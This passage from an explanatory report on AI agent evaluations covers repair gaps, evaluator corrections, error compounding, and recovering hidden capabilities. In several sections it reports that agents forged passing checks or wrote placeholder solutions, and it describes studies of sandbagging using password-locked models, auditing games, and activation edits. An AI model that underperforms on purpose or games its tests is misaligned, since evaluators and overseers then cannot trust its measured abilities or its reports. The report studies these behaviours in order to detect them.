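On a benchmark of 100 tasks, this might leave 25 for scoring. Each would be worth 4 points, so a repair gap of 8 points would come from only two tasks. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb. METR does the opposite, fixing spurious failures on a small development set and then running each task in a larger test set six times. That makes the final score more precise but gives evaluators fewer chances to find faults before the final test.

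Evaluators should also decide before the scored runs which faults they will fix, what messages they may send and how often. The Network considers such preregistration best practice, and *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, provides a protocol for it. When unexpected faults appear, evaluators can fix them and publish the score both with and without those fixes.

Every intervention needs a record of the run, the fault, the exact change and the result. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, advise evaluators to deal with faults in the test environment first, because these can distort any measurement of the model. When they searched the logs for refusals using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", they missed some because models refused in different ways, especially across model generations. An evaluator who fixed only the refusals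 found this way could help one model more than another.

Someone other than the evaluator should check the decisions about what to correct. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, an outside reviewer can read the test runs and confirm that each remaining failure has an explanation and isn't one the evaluator should have fixed. METR now has several people check runs flagged for possible cheating before it changes their scores. But outside evaluators aren't always fully independent. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published report.

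Under METR's rule, an evaluator's discretion must not lower the total score. This guards against a developer that wants its own model to score low on a test for dangerous abilities, which it could achieve by throwing out passes. The guidelines treat a significantly lower score after exclusions or reruns as evidence of gaming. If a pass looks undeserved, they recommend changing and repeating the task only when there is a clear bug or when new human trials show that the task is much easier than expected. An evaluator who suspects that the model has memorised a solution needs more specific evidence than an unusually high score.

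A developer advertising a coding model has the opposite incentive, which METR's rule does not restrain. METR acknowledges that its method overestimates a model's ability if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious. Honest evaluators can also make this mistake, particularly if they examine only failures.

Removing faulty tasks carries the same risk. Kirgis and colleagues excluded 25 of the 50 tasks in their airline benchmark because of errors, and the average share of tasks that agents passed five times out of five rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. Both percentages correspond to about 10 tasks, first out of 50 and then out of 25, so the excluded tasks had added almost nothing to the original score. Removing 25 valid but very hard tasks would have had the same effect, so the credibility of the increase depends on the evidence that each excluded task was broken.

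Kirgis and colleagues took the useful precaution of withholding the recorded results from the AI judges that first looked for wrongly graded runs. The judges saw the agent's work and the reference answer, and a person then checked each task. Dubois and colleagues recommend examining passes as well as failures, including passes that took suspiciously few steps.

### What official guidance leaves open

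Government guidance supports most of these safeguards but covers manual correction much less. The Network's document formally excludes tests of agents, although it says many of its practices apply to them. It tells evaluators to record faults and consider rerunning the affected parts. It has no rule for patching a run midway or counting a failure as a pass, so METR's 2024 guidelines remain more specific on both.

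*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), introduces NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary American guide. CAISI published the guide as a draft in January 2026, and the Network still cited it as a draft in July. According to the Princeton researchers, the draft's principles include comparability between models and getting the best performance from them. These goals conflict whenever a correction helps one model more than another.

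The Princeton researchers want the guide to add reliability as a principle, with several runs of every task, because they think one successful run doesn't show that a system is reliable. This is also an argument against reporting only whether a model eventually passed, since a model that passes once in eight attempts would get the same credit as one that passes every time.

### A report for one model

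An evaluator can avoid many of these disputes by publishing the effect of each correction separately, along with the engineering effort it took. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that a pass rate alone doesn't show how much more a model could achieve with each extra unit of that effort.

The table shows an example of such a report for an invented model that attempts 200 tasks. Each correction starts from the same 80 failures, so none builds on another.

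| Correction | Tasks passed | Score, % | Repair gap, points | Model cost | Person's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 120 | 60 | – | $200 | – |
| Blind resampling, one new attempt | 138 | 69 | 9 | $80 more | – |
| Self-repair, one round with test output | 144 | 72 | 12 | $80 more | – |
| Human feedback, one message per failure | 160 | 80 | 20 | $80 more | 20 hours |
| Manual patches to 10 runs | 126 | 63 | 3 | $10 more | 10 hours |

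The report should also give the model version, scaffold and token limit, whether the test output came from the scoring tests, and what the people giving feedback had seen. If they had read the reference solutions, readers would have to interpret the 20-point gap quite differently.

Self-repair passed six more tasks than blind resampling for the same money, a difference that could be due to chance. If a person's time costs $60 an hour, each additional pass costs about $3 with self-repair, $4 with blind resampling, $32 with human feedback and $102 with manual patches. Most of the patching time went into reading the 80 failed runs. That work may benefit later models if the evaluator fixes the faults permanently.

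The gaps can't be added together, because the same task may pass under more than one correction. Adding them here would give an impossible score of 104 per cent. A safety evaluator who wants to combine blind resampling, self-repair and manual patches needs the results for each task. Depending on the overlap, the model passed between 144 and 168 tasks (72 to 84 per cent) with at least one of the three.

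To compare the model with another, the evaluator could use the first-attempt and self-repair scores, provided both models had the same budget and rules. A company whose developers will read the code and explain its faults could use the 80 per cent score, and weigh the 20 hours against the time its developers would need to write those programs themselves. If the company plans to let the model work alone, even the 72 per cent score may be too optimistic, because the company's own tests may miss faults that the scoring tests caught.

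## What the gap between first and repaired scores says about capability

The invented model in the sample report passed 120 of its 200 tasks on the first attempt and 144 after one round of self-repair. It is tempting to conclude that the model could do the other 24 tasks all along. That follows only if:

- the corrected program really does the task;
- the correction supplied no part of the solution;
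- extra attempts alone don't explain the pass.

If all of this is true, the first attempt failed to show an ability that was already there, which is what hidden capability means.

### Where the argument can fail

A pass is weak evidence of capability if the agent cheated or fitted its repair to the test output, or if the tests check too little. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs on software, terminal and science tasks. Some agents wrote placeholder solutions or forged a passing check, most often where no automatic check would expose them.

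The first failure also may not reflect the model's ability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. In 26 of one system's 58 failures, a content filter stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. If such a task passes on a rerun, the first score was too low, but the model hasn't repaired anything.

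It is harder to decide whether a correction supplied part of the solution. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) offers an informal test. In the paper's terms, a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt makes it do so, and a prompt is unreasonable if it effectively provides the capability. If the capability is translating French words into English, a prompt can reasonably tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

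By that standard, "check where your loops end" is a reasonable correction for the faulty `count_odds` program, but "the range should end at n + 1" isn't. If the task doesn't say whether to include n, though, even saying only that the program failed reveals the answer, because only one other plausible reading is left.

Extra attempts can raise the repaired score even when feedback doesn't help. In Verma's placebo-controlled comparison, blind resampling did as well as feedback or better, so those repairs can't be attributed to feedback. The model still wrote correct programs, which show ability if it is unlikely to have written them by luck. When a task is only to pick which of ten categories an error belongs to, eight random guesses have a 57 per cent chance of including the right one. But a program that handles many inputs the model has never seen is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. For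 most coding tasks, then, a pass after blind resampling shows that the model can solve the task, though not on every attempt.

Using that ability requires finding the good attempt without the scoring tests. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to pick the most promising of several runs. On Terminal-Bench, its picks passed 90.2 per cent of the time, compared with 81.8 per cent for runs chosen at random. On SWE-bench Verified the gain was smaller, from 75.6 to 78.0 per cent.

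### Four causes of the same failure

Four different models could write the faulty `count_odds` loop. One hasn't learned that Python's `range` leaves out its end value. Another has learned this but fails to apply it in one program out of three. A third would fix the loop as soon as a test returned a wrong result, but it tested only n = 4, which doesn't expose the error. The fourth could write the function correctly but was trained to do badly on such requests.

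| Cause | Correction that exposes it | What the evaluator would see |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Add the missing fact to the original task | Fresh attempts keep failing until the fact appears |
| Unreliable execution | Blind resampling | Some fresh attempts pass without help |
| Failure to notice an error | A bare notice of failure | The notice helps more than a fresh attempt |
| Unwillingness to try | A general instruction to go ahead, or further training | Scores rise on many tasks at once |

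A person's explanation can fix any of the first three causes of failure, so a pass after an explanation doesn't show which one caused the failure. Telling the model only that its code failed also gives it another attempt, so the evaluator has to compare the result with blind resampling.

Agents seem to miss their own errors often. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run that Rahman and colleagues studied, and two AI judges assessed whether the agent ever acknowledged it. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. In the software tasks, agents failed to catch the mistake by reasoning in 76 per cent of cases, yet they solved the task 72 per cent of the time because failing tests and error messages revealed what they had missed. In the terminal tasks, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19 per cent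 of the tasks. Being told that they failed should therefore help the software agents more, since the terminal agents mostly knew already and needed a way to check whether a fix had worked.

Wang and colleagues found the same inattention in 95 failed runs. In 72 per cent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the information was already in the record, adding facts to the task would not have been the obvious fix. However, most of these tasks involved looking up answers, and an AI model annotated the runs.

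Their results are also relevant to manual patches. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

### A task with 20 steps

A large repair gap can come from unreliable execution alone. Suppose a model gets each step of a 20-step task right 95 per cent of the time, and one wrong step fails the task. The model then passes about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰).

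Now let the evaluator fix one error. The run passes if the model makes no error or exactly one. A single error can fall on any of the 20 steps, so its probability is

20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.38

and the success rate rises to about 74 per cent.

If the model instead repairs half of its errors itself, each step ends up right with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975, and the chance of finishing is 0.975²⁰, or about 60 per cent.

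The model could already do each step 19 times out of 20. It scored 36 per cent because the task requires 20 successes in a row, so the 38 points added by the evaluator's single fix don't reveal a lot of hidden capability.

Another model might do 19 of the steps perfectly but never be able to do the remaining one. The same fix raises its score from 0 to 100 per cent, but only because the evaluator has supplied an ability that the model lacks. Blind resampling distinguishes the two models. With three complete attempts, the unreliable model passes at least once about 74 per cent of the time, the same as with one fix, while the other model never passes.

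Real agents show a similar gap between succeeding sometimes and succeeding reliably. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, found that these horizons were four to six times shorter when models had to succeed 80 per cent of the time instead of half the time.

The assumed rate of self-repair is also plausible. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) classifies the successful runs of four versions of an agent on 36 tasks. In 39 to 44 per cent of those runs, the agent noticed an error and repaired it. Repaired runs make up about 40 per cent of the successes in the calculation above, but its numbers were invented, so the close match is luck.

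### If errors aren't independent

The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard and that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) explained METR's results with much the same assumption, that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute the work would take a person. This roughly fitted the data, which Ord took as a hint that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

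*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the assumption to connect step accuracy with task length. A model with step accuracy p has a success rate of s on tasks of

H = ln s / ln p

steps. At 95 per cent accuracy, the model passes half of the tasks that are 13 or 14 steps long. At 97.5 per cent, it passes half of those with about 27 steps. Repairing half of its errors would therefore double the length of task it can manage, even though its accuracy on a single step would barely change. The paper goes on to show that real models don't keep a constant accuracy over long tasks.

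Rahman and colleagues measured how much real errors depend on one another. In software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 per cent of the time after a wrong one. Over a long run, those rates make an average of 4.8 per cent of steps wrong, almost the same as in the invented example. The next table shows how different patterns of error affect the 20-step task.

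| Assumption | Passes unaided, % | Passes with one error fixed, % |
|---|---|---|
| Every step is right 95% of the time | 36 | 74 |
| The same, but the model repairs half its errors | 60 | 91 |
| Steps are right 99% of the time on half the tasks and 91% on the others | 48 | 72 |
| Errors cluster at the rates above | 54 | 76 to 88 |

The score in the last row ranges from 76 to 88 per cent, depending on when the evaluator makes the fix. It is 76 per cent if the evaluator patches the finished work, because by then one error has often led to others. It is 88 per cent if the evaluator fixes the error immediately and the next step is as likely to succeed as it would be after a correct step.

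In every row except the second, average step accuracy is about 95 per cent, yet the gap ranges from just over 20 points to 38. So an evaluator can infer little about how good a model is at individual steps from the size of its repair gap without knowing how its errors are distributed. Errors probably cluster partly because some tasks are hard and agents make more errors at every step of them, as in the third row. The figures from Rahman and colleagues don't show how many later errors were caused by earlier ones.

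*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict, and attributes this to positive correlation between errors. Correlation alone can't explain the drop, because clustering errors without changing their average rate makes flawless runs more common, as the table shows. Steps that get harder as tasks get longer would explain it. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found evidence for this by giving two open-weight reasoning models the same generated problems at two lengths. In all four preregistered experiments, the models did the shared first steps less accurately when the task had twice as many steps. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. An evaluator who measures step accuracy on short tasks will therefore tend to overestimate it on long ones.

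Evaluators can't tell from overall scores where in a task a model's errors fall. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped his earlier assumption of a constant failure rate and concluded that an agent's risk of failing falls as a task proceeds. Zhao shows that curves of success against task length can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the risk within each task is constant. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. To locate the errors, evaluators need to run the same task repeatedly and, better still, check the individual steps.

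### What a pass proves and a failure doesn't

A genuine pass proves that the model can do the task under the conditions of that run, including its scaffold, budget and amount of help. If a person pointed out two bugs along the way, the pass shows that the model can do the task with that help.

A failure after repair proves much less. Greenblatt and colleagues note that it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, since an undiscovered prompt may bring it out. The number of attempts also matters. A model with a 14 per cent chance of success per attempt will fail 20 times in a row about one time in 20, but it has a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If all 20 failures were repairs of a single program that was beyond repair, they are even weaker evidence of what the model could do with a fresh start.

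A repaired score is therefore closer to a floor than a ceiling, provided the passes are genuine.

### Tests in which the answer is known

Nobody knows the full ability of an ordinary model, so nobody can tell how much of it an evaluation has missed. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by training models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password measures what the model can do, and an evaluator without the password tries to reach that score.

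The coding experiments hid the ability of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter coding model by having it imitate Pythia-1B, a far weaker model, on problems from APPS and MBPP. They tested two ways of recovering the ability, both of which involve further training.

They trained the locked model on demonstrations, which were correct answers written by GPT-4. On tasks with long answers, such as code, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Lower-quality demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, often left the locked model far below the score it gets with the password, no matter how many it was trained on.

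When the model was trained with rewards, it was not given correct answers. In one version, the model wrote solutions to 640 problems in each of 50 rounds, a checker marked them, and the model trained on the best 64. This resembles blind resampling, except that the model learns from its successes. The training recovered most of the coding ability. It worked much less well in mathematics because the locked model began by imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never finds a right answer, so it had too few successes to learn from. Blind resampling would also produce too few correct answers in this case.

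Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a capability hidden by a trained-in lock may be easier to recover than one hidden for other reasons. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) followed with a harder test. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in an evaluation. One team at the UK's AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability, and another team had to find those two. The second team classified one of the five models correctly by prompting them, reading transcripts and measuring their internal activity, and classified two correctly by training the models.

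Prompting was unreliable at recovering the hidden abilities, and often raised the scores of harmless models just as much. Training on one correct demonstration of the right task recovered all of them. But the team ran out of time to try this on every model, so they missed one case that training would probably have revealed.

The same training also raised the scores of some models that were not hiding any ability. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions. At noughts and crosses, the correction clearly supplied the solution. The demonstration contained a winning sequence of moves and the opponent always played the same way, so several models reached almost 100 per cent.

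Even when a model was hiding ability, the gain in its score could greatly overstate how much it was hiding. On a set of computer security puzzles, the password raised one model's score by 13 points, while a single demonstration raised it by about 35. Unless the password released only part of what the lock had hidden, about 22 of the 35 points came from something other than hidden ability. An evaluator without the password would have seen only the 35-point rise and could easily have attributed all of it to hidden ability.

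In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recovered hidden abilities without further training. They compared a model's internal activity when it answered honestly and when it underperformed, then set a few of the values that differed to their honest levels. On eleven locked models, this recovered between 94 and 101 per cent of the performance gap on multiple-choice questions. The edit contains no information about the individual question, so it can't supply the answer.

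Their results for code were less consistent. The method worked on three models specialised in programming, but it was fragile on a general reasoning model and failed completely against a lock that disrupts the model's internal activity at every step. It also needs examples of honest behaviour to copy, which an evaluator who suspects a model of hiding an ability may not have.

None of the three studies used error fixing to recover the hidden ability, so their high recovery rates don't carry over to repaired scores. An evaluator could test whether fixing errors recovers it by giving a locked model several rounds of self-repair and comparing the result with its score with the password. Self-repair would probably recover little, because the model would also imitate a weaker one when writing the repairs. A person's explanations might raise the score more, but the evaluator would have to work out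 how much of the increase came from the person.

The studies also leave out the newest systems. Taylor and colleagues used locked models built on Llama-3.3-70B, released in 2024, and Le and colleagues used locked models with at most 32 billion parameters. Nobody has published such a test on Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

### How other kinds of elicitation compare

A model has usually been through a lot of elicitation before an outside evaluator sees it. After a model learns to predict text, its developer trains it further to follow instructions and use tools, which is called post-training. In 2024, METR published a study of how much OpenAI's post-training had added to GPT-4 and how much METR could add itself. The study used 195 tasks in programming, system administration, security and question answering.

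| Version of the agent | Score, % |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before post-training, simple scaffold | 5 |
| GPT-4 after post-training (June 2023 version), simple scaffold | 30 |
| The same model with METR's additions | 38 |

METR's additions included better prompts and more tools. The agent also proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on about 9,000 human ratings, chose one. The 8-point gain from these additions was not statistically significant. OpenAI's post-training made about as much difference as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

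METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent. If so, we should expect a modest repair gap on a finished model. But Claude Opus 4.5 gained 36 points on CORE-Bench from a different scaffold, so large gains are still possible.

The 5 per cent figure may also be too low, since METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained version. The study doesn't show whether post-training revealed existing ability or added new ability, and repaired scores have the same problem.

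Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared elicitation methods by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Two of their examples resemble error fixing in coding evaluations. LATS, an agent that explores several solutions and can learn from its mistakes, improved HumanEval results as much as over ten times the training compute would have, but cost about 80 times as much to run. A method for choosing among thousands of programs written by AlphaCode, a competitive programming system, was worth about six times the training compute. The estimates rely on other people's results, so Davidson and colleagues put little weight on any single one. The LATS figure compares the agent with a simple prompt, so it also includes any gain from the extra attempts.

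### Have repaired scores predicted later performance?

If a repaired score reveals hidden capability, a better scaffold should eventually let the same model reach that score without the corrections. METR's 2024 guidelines recommend a similar check, comparing evaluators' projections with what agents later achieve. No published study appears to have made this comparison for repaired scores.

The check would have to use the same version of the model, because a newer model that reaches the old repaired score may be more capable. METR's 2025 paper on time horizons found that newer models were much better at adapting to their mistakes, whereas GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. This suggests that models now make some of the corrections that people once made for them, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 already had the ability to do so.

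Matching the total would not be enough either. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks on its first attempt and another 12 after repair, and fails the other 28 both times. Later, it passes 75 tasks unaided with each of two better scaffolds.

| Result in the original test | Tasks | Passed with scaffold A | Passed with scaffold B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed first time | 60 | 58 | 58 |
| Passed only after repair | 12 | 11 | 5 |
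| Failed both times | 28 | 6 | 12 |

Both totals are close to the repaired score of 72. With scaffold A, the model passes nearly all of the tasks it had previously solved only after repair and few of those it had failed twice, so successful repair identified tasks the model could do. With scaffold B, it passes about 40 per cent of each group, so successful repair did not predict which tasks it could do, and the total is close to 72 by coincidence.

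The closest existing evidence covers only scaffolds. CORE-Bench shows how much Opus 4.5 gained from Claude Code, but nobody had first given the model a round of repairs in the old scaffold, so there was no prediction to compare with the result. An evaluator who wants to run the check on a current model needs to record now which tasks pass only after correction, and needs the developer to keep that version of the model available.
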